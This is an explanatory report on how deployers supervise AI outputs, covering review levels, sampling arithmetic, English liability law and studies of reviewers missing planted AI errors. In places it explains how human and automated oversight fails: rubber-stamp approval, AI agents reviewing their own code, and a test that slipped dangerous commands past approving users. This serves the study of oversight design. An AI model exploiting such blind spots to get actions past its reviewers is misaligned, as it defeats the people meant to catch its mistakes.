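# Levels of human supervision of AI outputs and their effect on legal liability

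## The levels of supervision and the ways a deployer can become liable

Human supervision of an AI system means people checking its outputs. An output is any one thing the system produces, such as a letter, a score, a diagnosis, a decision or an action. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or offers it to the public. The developer, often a different company, built it. Deployers differ a good deal in how many outputs they check. Some have an employee read every output before it takes effect, while others read a sample or only the cases that look odd, or just watch the monthly figures. The choice affects how many mistakes get through and who pays when a mistake harms somebody, though its effect on who pays is much greater in some areas of law than in others.

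Suppose an AI system writes all of the 10,000 decision letters that a firm sends its customers each month. Each letter tells a customer whether the firm has granted a request, such as a claim or a refund, and why. The firm could supervise these letters in six ways, ordered here roughly from the most human reading to the least.

| Level | Who looks | At what | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
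| Full review | Case handlers | All 10,000 letters | Before posting | Correct or withhold any letter |
| Retrospective review | Case handlers or auditors | Posted letters, all or some | After posting | Send a correction, reopen the decision, compensate |
| Random sampling | A quality team | 200 letters chosen by chance | Before or after posting | Correct those 200, report on the likely state of the rest |
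| Flagged review | Experienced staff | Perhaps 600 letters that a rule, a confidence score or a complaint picked out | Before posting for rules and scores, after it for complaints | Hold or correct the flagged letters |
| General review | A manager | Totals, trends and complaint numbers | At intervals, after posting | Pause or reconfigure the whole system |
| None | Nobody | Nothing | Never | None in use |

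Full review is the most expensive level, but its cost depends on how long the reviewer spends on each letter. At three minutes a letter, the job takes 500 hours a month and needs three or four full-time employees, while at twenty seconds it takes about 56 hours, which one part-time employee can cover. In either case, the firm could truthfully say that a person reviews every letter.

Review is retrospective if it happens after the letters are sent, whether it covers every letter or only a few. By the time the reviewer opens a letter, the customer has read it and perhaps acted on it, so correcting a mistake takes a second letter and sometimes a payment.

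If every letter has the same chance of selection, the share of bad letters among the 200 is a fair estimate of the share among the 9,800 that nobody read. A supervisor who takes the top 200 from the pile can't rely on that estimate. Sampling helps the customers whose letters went unread only if the firm acts on what it learns, by correcting the system or going back through the month's letters.

Under flagged review, staff read only the letters the firm expects to be problematic, such as refusals above £5,000 or letters to which the system gave a low confidence score. The review misses any error that the flag doesn't catch. A fluent but wrong letter about £80 is sent without review if the system gave it a high confidence score, and a complaint helps only if the customer notices the mistake and writes in.

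The manager who does general review might see refusals rise from 20% to 35% in the week after a software update, which a case handler reading letters one by one could easily miss. She would not see errors that cancel out, such as one customer wrongly refused and another wrongly paid, because the totals stay the same. At the bottom level, where nobody looks at outputs, people still chose the system, wrote its instructions and decided whether to test it before launch, and a claimant may find carelessness in those decisions. Firms can also combine levels, and most large operations probably should.

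### Coverage, timing, depth and authority

The six names combine four things that vary separately. Coverage is the share of outputs that a person examines. Timing is whether the examination comes before or after the output takes effect. Depth is what the person checks and how closely. Authority is what the person may do about a mistake.

The distinction matters for nominal review, in which an employee formally approves each output without really examining it. Our firm's reviewer faces about 500 letters every working day, with an approve button under each. Coverage is 100%, the timing is ideal, and she has full authority to stop any letter, but by mid-afternoon she is approving them with almost no checking. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems of this kind, in which people are present to tick a box but the design neither enables nor respects their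 judgment. They call the result "a veneer of human oversight" over an essentially automatic process.

The depth of a review depends partly on how much time the reviewer has and partly on what she can see. A reviewer who sees only the letter can catch a rude phrase or an arithmetic error, but she needs the customer's file and the policy to catch a letter that applies the wrong policy to the customer. Manheim and Homewood say that supervision is useful only if the supervisor understands the system, which generally means knowing its inputs and outputs, how its parts interact and how it responds to change. They add that checking logs for past errors works only if the procedure can establish what happened.

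A reviewer may spot every error and still lack the authority to act. A junior employee may have no permission to hold a letter back, or the system may post each letter after an hour whether or not she has finished. Manheim and Homewood base their terminology on a definition of control from management research, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". They use "control" for what happens before or during operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for later review, or for policy and governance, that aims to detect failures, correct them or create incentives to avoid the next one. Full review before posting is therefore control, retrospective review is oversight, and flagged review needs both. An alert about a strange letter prevents nothing unless somebody can stop the letter, which is why Manheim and Homewood hold that preventive oversight always depends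 on control.

The boundary depends partly on how one describes the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. One can describe the inspector as an outside check on the machine, or as part of a single system that includes both. They regard the choice as a management decision with practical consequences, and ask organisations to state in either case how the supervision works and what it is for.

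### Human in, on and out of the loop

Engineers had terms for levels of human supervision long before language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, set out a ten-step scale of automation. The human does the whole job at the first step. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. Further up, the computer acts first and tells the human afterwards, and at the top it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. A shorter set of terms became common later, notably in the debate on autonomous weapons. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval, one with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, and one with the human out of the loop acts alone.

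These terms describe a person's role in a single decision, so several of them can apply at once in a firm that makes many decisions. If a firm produces 10,000 letters a month, holds 600 flagged ones for approval and posts the rest automatically, a human is in the loop for 6% of the letters and out of it for 94%. The terms also don't measure how closely anyone reviews the letters. "On the loop" can describe both an auditor who reads every letter the day after it is posted and a manager who has never read one. An employee who spends all afternoon pressing the approve button is in the loop for every letter, however little attention each one gets.

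Manheim and Homewood trace part of the problem to the models of autonomy behind the terms for supervision. These models usually assume a single cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with people either inside or outside it, and they concentrate on deciding and acting. But most of the known failures, such as a supervisor losing track of the situation, occur during orienting, when a person works out what is going on.

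### How much checking organisations do

Most British businesses that use AI say they check its outputs. The main evidence is *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses conducted for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) between February and May 2025. Of the 700 businesses that used AI, 67% reported significant human input or checking, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, used these answers in a draft impact assessment in March 2026. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that 84% of adopters check outputs, 67% check them significantly and 2% have no oversight. The 84% combines the businesses that reported significant or some checking. Adding those that reported a little raises the figure to 94%.

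Respondents rated their own effort and were not asked what share of outputs anyone read. A firm that carefully checks one letter in fifty and a firm that glances at all of them could both have answered "significant". The follow-up interviews are more informative about practice. Most businesses said that they always reviewed outputs, but the person who had used the tool usually did the checking, and only a few businesses had a set procedure, typically a checklist. Some did no checking, and one large firm said "there is no oversight required" for its use of ChatGPT to save time on routine tasks.

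Among the AI users DSIT surveyed, 85% used tools that process or generate text, often by asking for a draft and reading what comes back, which is quite different from posting 10,000 letters. Only 7% used agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. Finance offers a better comparison for decisions made at volume. According to Bank of England figures from 2024, cited by the ICO, 55% of AI applications at UK financial firms involved automated decision-making, and only 2% of those automated uses were fully autonomous. Humans therefore had some role in nearly all of those uses too, though the figure doesn't measure whether they read anything.

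Reading every AI output becomes hard once output grows faster than staff time, and by 2026 this had happened in software. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by the company's deputy chief information security officer, Clinton, reports that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes about 80% of the code the company merges. Once most developers were running several AI agents at a time, Clinton writes, the team could move only as fast as people could review code.

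Anthropic responded by using several levels of supervision at once, depending on the code's risk. People still review regulated and critical code, and some entire codebases require strict human approval. For other code, several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task, examine a proposed change, and some changes need only automated approval. The company logs every automated approval with its reasons, and people read a sample weighted towards the riskier ones, which falls between random sampling and flagged review. Security staff also watch a dashboard of key measures, which is general review. New AI reviewers start in what Clinton calls shadow mode, in which they post comments for human approval until the company trusts them. His team also tries to slip malicious changes past them.

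Anthropic is describing its own practice with its own product, so its claims of success deserve some caution. Clinton reports the same practice at the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its proposed changes. Mistakes in code are also easier to undo than mistakes in letters, because an engineer can often reverse a bad change within minutes, but nobody can unsend a refusal letter.

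According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, only 16% of the company's proposed code changes drew substantive review comments before it introduced its automated reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. The increase suggests that reviewers had been missing things worth a comment, even though humans made the approval decisions throughout, but some changes without comments may just have been good. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team behind Claude Code, the company's programming tool, keeps a complete mental model of the code.

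Other software teams describe similar pressure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote, and only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and so benefits from the finding about bottlenecks. The 14% figure is consistent with DSIT's interviews, in which British businesses described a lack of set procedures.

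Three members of the Claude Code team go further. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, they call "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. That view is reasonable in engineering, but it is harder to adopt in law because several legal rules depend on whether a person looked at the output.

### Who can be liable, and on what basis

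Suppose one of the 10,000 letters wrongly refuses a customer's claim, and she borrows at high interest to pay a bill that the firm should have covered. She cannot sue the AI system, because a defendant must have legal personality, the status that lets someone own property, make contracts and owe damages. People and companies have it, but software does not under the law of England or any other major jurisdiction. Software also has no assets from which she could collect damages. She has to claim against a person or an organisation, most obviously the firm.

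Employers are often liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even when the employer itself did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability requires two legal persons, so Whittaker concludes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, but an employer can be for an employee who acts wrongfully while using one. Adding a reviewer therefore adds a person whose carelessness the firm may have to pay for. Without a reviewer, the customer must show that the firm itself was at fault, perhaps in how it chose, tested or set up the system.

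Whittaker was summarising the work of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), to which he contributed as a member of its expert group. The UKJT is an initiative of LawtechUK, a legal technology programme. The Ministry of Justice supports it and Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge and the Master of the Rolls, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Its task is to clarify how English law applies to new technologies. On 7 July 2026, after a public consultation, it published a Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which six barristers drafted. The Statement covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. It excludes data protection and public authorities' use of AI, among other subjects, so it does not settle when a decision about a person counts as automated.

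The Statement is persuasive but not binding, so a judge may follow its reasoning or reject it. The UKJT disclaims any intention to give legal advice, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out. The Statement will probably still carry weight. Few disputes over AI liability have reached the English courts, so judges have little case law to follow instead, and they have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes.

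The UKJT divides civil liability into liability that people take on voluntarily, chiefly by contract, and liability that the law imposes on them. Our customer probably has a contract with the firm, and a lawyer would read that first. If the firm promised to pay valid claims, refusing a valid claim breaks that promise, no matter how many people read the letter. If it promised only to handle claims with reasonable care, the amount of checking becomes part of the dispute.

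Where no contract covers the harm, the main route is negligence, liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The claimant must first establish a duty of care, a legal obligation to take care not to harm people in her position. Drivers automatically owe one to other road users. For purely financial loss, such as the interest on her loan, the courts are stricter and generally require a special relationship in which the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant, according to the account of the draft Statement in CMS's *UKJT consultation*.

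Supervision bears most directly on the next element, breach, which means conduct that fell below the standard of reasonable care. The UKJT, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, expects much to depend on the system's capabilities, its autonomy and the supervision that somebody "exercised or should have" exercised over it.

The last element is causation. The ordinary test is whether the harm would have happened but for the breach, and the harm must also be of a foreseeable kind. When the alleged breach is a failure to review, causation depends on whether someone who read this letter would have noticed the mistake. That depends on the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer recognises as wrong when shown them. A firm that skipped a review can argue that a reviewer would have missed the error anyway.

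English courts have relaxed the "but for" test in some hard cases, and the UKJT sees no reason why they could not do so for AI. Mills & Reeve describe two lines of authority. In *Fairchild*, science could not establish which of several exposures to asbestos had caused a worker's cancer, and the House of Lords held it was enough that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk. In the second line, where several wrongdoers each contribute to a harm, a court may ask whether one of them contributed materially, even though the harm would have occurred without that party's involvement. Both could matter when a developer's faulty model and a deployer's poor checking contribute to the same letter.

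The elements of negligence are much the same in the United States, where state law mostly governs. EU countries have their own rules on fault, usually in a civil code, and EU legislation supplements them.

Strict liability does not depend on whether the defendant was careless. In the UK the standard example is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which the producer of a defective product pays for injury and certain damage to property without any proof of fault. The Act covers tangible goods, so it applies to a robot with AI inside but very likely not to a program that writes letters. Outside such regimes, and without negligence or a promised result, losses usually "lie where they fall", as CMS put it, which means the customer bears them.

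## How many errors each level can catch

A wrong letter gets through if nobody reads it, or if somebody reads it and doesn't notice the mistake. A short formula covers both cases. Let N be the number of outputs and p the share of them that are wrong, so that the system produces N × p errors. Let c be the chance that a wrong output reaches a reviewer, and s the catch rate, the chance that she then recognises it as wrong. Reviewers catch a share c × s of the errors, and the expected number that escape is:

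N × p × (1 − c × s)

Suppose that our firm's system produces 10,000 letters a month, that 1% of them (100 letters) are wrong, and that the firm's reviewers have a catch rate of 70%. The 70% is only an assumption, since measured catch rates vary widely.

| Level | Letters read | Chance that a wrong letter reaches a reviewer (c) | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 100% | 70 | 30 |
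| Flagged review of 5%, with a flag that picks up 60% of errors | 500 | 60% | 42 | 58 |
| Random sample of 5% | 500 | 5% | 3.5 | 96.5 |
| General review | 0 | 0% | 0 | 100 |

With a random sample, c is the share of letters that staff read. Flagging raises c well above that share because flagged letters are more likely to be wrong. In this example, reviewers find one error for every 12 letters they read under flagged review, compared with one for every 143 under full review or random sampling.

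Nominal review has the same c as full review but a catch rate near zero. If the employee who approves the letters notices 5% of the mistakes, 95 wrong letters go out, about as many as under the random sample. Full review catches fewer errors than the flagged review in the table if its catch rate falls below 42%, which may well happen when the reviewer spends only twenty seconds on each letter.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful and equally easy to spot. It also leaves out when the review happens. If reviewers read the letters after they are posted, all 100 wrong ones reach customers, and the errors that "escape" are the ones the firm never corrects.

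Auditors make a similar distinction between what they examine and what they notice. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of US public companies. Its *AS 2315* defines sampling risk as the chance that an auditor who tests a sample reaches a different conclusion than he would by testing everything. Nonsampling risk includes his failure to recognise a misstatement in a document he has examined, and it remains even if he examines every document. The standard's current wording, which changes on 15 December 2026, treats this risk as one that good planning and supervision can make negligible, but that is hard to assume for a reviewer with 500 letters a day.

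### What a random sample measures

A 5% random sample protects only three or four of the 100 customers who would get a wrong letter. Firms sample mainly to estimate how often the system makes mistakes, and the accuracy of that estimate depends much more on the number of letters read than on the percentage. A sample of 500 gives almost as accurate an estimate for a million letters as for 10,000.

If each letter has a chance p of being wrong and errors occur independently, the chance that all n letters in a sample are right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 40% for a sample of 50 letters, 87% for 200 and over 99% for 500. The reviewer must also notice the error. If the reviewer catches each wrong letter with probability s, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p × s)^n. With a catch rate of 70%, that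 chance is about 75% for 200 letters and 97% for 500.

If the reviewers read 300 letters and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be well above zero. Statisticians find an upper limit by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the error rate at which a sample of n letters would be clean only 5% of the time. The answer is very close to 3/n, so the method is called the rule of three. So 300 clean letters support an error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For our firm, 1% means 100 wrong letters a month, so even a clean sample of 300 is compatible with the error rate assumed in the table. To support a rate below 0.1%, the firm would need 3,000 clean letters.

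The rule assumes that the reviewer would have noticed any error in front of her. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to research on the harms of medical treatments, tells readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before applying the rule to a trial that reported none. If our reviewer recognises only 70% of errors, finding none in 300 letters limits the rate of errors she would recognise (p × s) to 1%, and the actual error rate (p) to 1% divided by 0.7, or about 1.4%. She would have to read about 430 letters without finding an error to lower the limit on p to 1%.

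Reviewers can also mark good letters as wrong. Epidemiologists allow for both missed cases and false alarms when they test whether a disease has disappeared from an area. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on a tapeworm disease, calculates the expected number of positive tests by adding the true positives that the test detects to the false alarms. If 1% of 500 letters contain errors, a reviewer who catches 70% of them but also rejects 1% of good letters would report between eight and nine errors, about five of them false alarms. The firm would then estimate an error rate of 1.7% instead of 1%. Having a second reader check the rejected letters would remove most of that distortion.

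A sample also covers only the set of items it was drawn from. The PCAOB notes that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. Similarly, sampling posted letters won't reveal a customer who never received one because the system lost their request.

### Selection bias in flagged review

In the flagged review above, reviewers find 42 errors in 500 letters, a rate of 8.4%. A manager who applied that rate to all 10,000 letters that month would expect 840 errors, when there are only 100. He could also wrongly assume that the flag had caught nearly every error. He can't check either assumption from the flagged letters alone, because they would look the same whether the other 9,500 contained 40 errors or 400.

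Audit standards prohibit this inference. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, auditors may select items that are suspicious, unusual or prone to error, but the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance similarly advises drug companies not to calculate the frequency of a side effect from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in. Its preferred method is the rule of three, applied to the patients in trials.

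Most errors that flagged review misses look ordinary, such as a fluent message that refuses a small claim by citing an exclusion that doesn't apply. If the customer doesn't appeal because they assume the firm knows its own policy, the firm's complaint figures look slightly better than they should.

Confidence scores are a weak way to catch errors because language models are often confident when they are wrong. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers to questions that the models were able to answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of those false answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. The scores may also be too similar to show which outputs to review first. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a model classified changes in patients' treatment,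 and 96% of its confidence scores were at least 8 out of 10. To bring the remaining error down to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of the patients if they chose them at random, 62% if they started with the lowest confidence scores, and 45% if they used a better-calibrated flag.

The 60% assumed for our firm's flag is generous, because the flag selects only 5% of letters. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked AI translations from Pali by risk and estimated that reviewing the riskiest 20% would catch 40% of the major errors. Even in the lowest-risk 20%, it found some error in 10% of passages. The exact figures are uncertain because a panel of language models judged what counted as an error.

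A firm can catch more errors by sending more cases to human review, though the gain may be small. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) used the confidence of two recent models, Opus and GPT-5.5, to choose which cases people should review. Reviewers received about 68% of the errors the models would have made, while the models decided roughly half of the cases alone. Combining confidence with other signals raised the share of errors sent to review to 87%, but left only 21% of cases for automatic decision. Choosing the same number of cases at random would have included about 79% of the errors, so most of the improvement came from reviewing more cases.

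A probe, a small program that reads a model's internal states, can be a better signal of error than the model's own estimate that its answer is true. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes on financial questions. When reviewers could read 20% of the answers, choosing them by probe instead of by the model's estimate caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors for one small model and 12 points more for another. For a third model, the probe did no better than the best combination of signals from the output. A firm that rents a model from its developer usually can't see the internal states, and so can't use a probe.

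### Trends, repeated faults and rare severe errors

The more letters a firm sends, the smaller the change in refusal rate a manager can detect through general review. Our firm sends about 2,500 a week, and chance moves its usual refusal rate of 20% by about 0.8 percentage points in either direction. A manager can be sure that a jump to 35% is a real change, but a rise to 21% could easily be chance.

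Our 100 wrong letters would produce that one extra point if all of them were wrongful refusals. A manager who compared several months might suspect something if the error began in March. But if the system has made the error since its launch, she has only ever seen 21%, so she needs a figure from somewhere else to compare it with, such as the refusal rate of the human case handlers whom the system replaced. Auditors call this kind of comparison an analytical procedure, and the PCAOB includes investigating significant differences from expected amounts as part of it. Even then, a difference of one point might only mean that customers are making different claims.

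The escaped-error formula gives an average, and actual results can differ greatly from it when many errors share a cause. Suppose the system misreads one exclusion and wrongly refuses all 100 flood claims in a month. A reviewer who knows the exclusion will stop nearly all of the refusals, and one who doesn't will approve them all. If there is a 70% chance that the reviewer knows it, the expected number of escaped errors is still about 30, but the actual number will be close to either 0 or 100. Language models do repeat errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some of their confident false answers were systematic and recurred across different settings.

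Random sampling works much better against a repeated fault than the table suggests. A sample of 500 letters would contain about five of the flood refusals, and the chance of it containing none is below 1%. Once a reviewer recognises one and somebody traces the cause, the firm can search for the other 99. If the fault affected 2,000 letters, a sample of 20 would almost certainly include one. The benefit depends on the firm searching for the remaining faulty letters, which is why the PCAOB asks auditors to consider the nature and cause of misstatements as well as their number.

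The reverse is true of rare, severe errors. Suppose that two letters a month wrongly cancel a customer's health cover. Each month, a 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and the chance that the reviewer also recognises it is 7%. By the end of a year, 24 customers would have received such a letter, and the firm would have had a 57% chance of noticing the problem at all. Flagging by consequence, so that a reviewer reads every letter that cancels cover however confident the system is, is cheaper than enlarging the sample. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting some sampling risk, and to sample the others.

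### Combined designs

A firm can read all the flagged letters, which finds errors efficiently, and add a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many errors flagged review misses. Suppose our firm reads its 500 flagged letters and 300 of the other 9,500. The extra reading catches only about one more error a month, so 57 escape instead of 58, but it lets the firm estimate the total. If reviewers find 42 errors among the flagged letters and one in the sample, dividing by the catch rate gives 60 and about 1.4. There are roughly 32 times as many unflagged letters as sampled ones, so the 1.4 becomes 45, and the estimate for the month is 105 wrong letters.

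An estimate based on a single discovered error is very rough. In about four months out of ten, the sample would show no errors, and the rule of three would then allow for up to 136 wrong letters among the unflagged ones. The firm can get a usable figure by pooling several months' results, provided the system hasn't changed in the meantime.

The same correction works for any sample in which some outputs were more likely to be selected, as long as the firm records each output's chance of selection. In the Pali translations, the raw error rate was 18.1% because the sample deliberately included more risky passages than a random sample would. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* put the rate at 12.2% after weighting each group by its real size. Anthropic, which reads a sample of automated code approvals that favours the riskier ones, could estimate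 their error rate in the same way.

Oversampling also helps with uncommon types of output. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of errors in AI coding assistants' answers, drew extra samples from the rarer kinds of answer because a uniform sample would have included too few of them. An AI did most of the grading. A researcher checked 200 verdicts that reported a problem and 200 that reported none, and agreed with between 93% and 98% of them, depending on the category. A firm that checked only the reported problems would not find the errors its automated reviewer had missed.

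Early results can show which outputs to check next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited an AI's labels for LinkedIn records, including records the AI had left unflagged. In a pilot of 350 records, cases the AI had missed accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the final analysis, so the next round of checking needed to focus on unflagged records. After an added location rule reduced the misses, they accounted for about half of the bias, so both flagged and unflagged records needed checking. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a related design, in which a model rates every output and experts rate a planned subsample. The number of expert ratings needed depends on how well the model's ratings predict the experts'.

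The remaining problem is how large the random sample should be and when to change its size. Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling for this. An inspector draws a random sample from each lot, a batch made under essentially the same conditions, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also covers data, records and administrative procedures, so a week's letters could form a lot.

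*Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example that fits our firm. Inspectors test 52 items from a lot of 10,000 and accept the lot if they find no more than three defects. Otherwise, they inspect the whole lot and replace every defective item. When 3% of items are defective, they accept 93% of lots, so the average defect rate falls only to 2.8%. When 10% are defective, they reject most lots, and the average falls to 2.2%. The plan therefore removes most errors in a very bad month but few in a mediocre one. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every defect. In office work, the equivalent response to a failed sample is to inspect every record from the period and redo the wrong ones, according to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*.

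Standards also contain rules for making inspection stricter or looser as results come in. The rules below come from the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). SQC Online's chart, *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, shows very similar rules.

| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
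| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten lots in a row pass with few defects in total, and production is steady |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to a complete stop | Five lots fail under tightened inspection |

The 2026 ISO edition relaxes inspection further by letting a producer with a good record skip inspection of some lots. After ten good lots, inspectors check only two in five, chosen at random. ISO applies these rules separately to each production process. For an AI system, a new model version or a rewritten prompt should probably count as a new process and return the firm to normal inspection, because the old record may no longer be a good guide to the system's errors.

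The Department of Defense applies the switching rules separately to each class of defect, so a firm could tolerate some clumsy wording but tighten inspection after a few wrongful refusals. The Department warns that its plans don't suit processes whose defects are measured in parts per million. It also states that an acceptable defect level doesn't give the contractor the right to supply any defective unit. Similarly, a firm's internal target of 1% doesn't change its contract with a customer.

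Our firm might read 125 random unflagged letters each week and fail the week if reviewers find more than one error. At the present error rate of 0.4% among unflagged letters, about 95% of weeks would pass. If a new fault raised the rate to 2%, roughly half the weeks would fail, and there would be an 84% chance of two failures within five weeks, which would trigger tightened inspection. The system would have produced nearly 240 unflagged wrong letters during those five weeks.

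## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The 70% catch rate assumed for our firm's reviewers is near the top of the range researchers have measured. Studies in medicine and software have found rates from about 14% to about 75%. Most of them use planted errors. The researchers make some of the AI's answers wrong on purpose, mix them with correct ones and count how often people accept the wrong ones. This method provides a known right answer, which ordinary work seldom does, but it usually makes errors far more common than they are in practice.

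### Doctors shown wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors who saw unaltered suggestions. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

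The misled doctors' score of 76.1% understates the effect of the planted errors because it includes the three cases with sound advice. If they did as well as the other group on those three, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with a planted error.

An earlier experiment on mammograms produced much worse results. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

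| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated, but the differences between the rows may still be useful to a deployer. Very experienced readers resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of the images where the AI was wrong.

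Studies of other medical tasks had similar results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but misled them on hard cases. The most favourable figure is for electrocardiograms. *Black Box Warning* reports that clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, which implies that they rejected it in about three quarters. The mistake led to unnecessary drug treatment in 10% of cases.

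### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. The 1,411 participants were human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more.

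About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that it considered gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, participants on average favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the generic AI, they disadvantaged both women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, despite the warning.

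Participants did not follow either AI especially closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Because participants overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences, a high override rate is poor evidence that reviewers are removing discrimination.

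The payments may have discouraged participants from correcting the AI. The generic AI predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 84.5%), so a participant who ignored its predictions for women might expect to earn less. Real employers and lenders can create the same conflict by rewarding staff for results. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in a summary that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

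This experiment doesn't provide a catch rate because there was no right choice between two applicants. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies a legal version of this problem. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, human overseers are expected to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. For discrimination, that means applying EU law, which depends heavily on context, and not just the statistical measure of fairness that the system's developer chose. It is difficult to prove that the AI unduly influenced an overseer when there is no agreed right answer.

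### Approval habits in coding tools

For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to see how they would respond to a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

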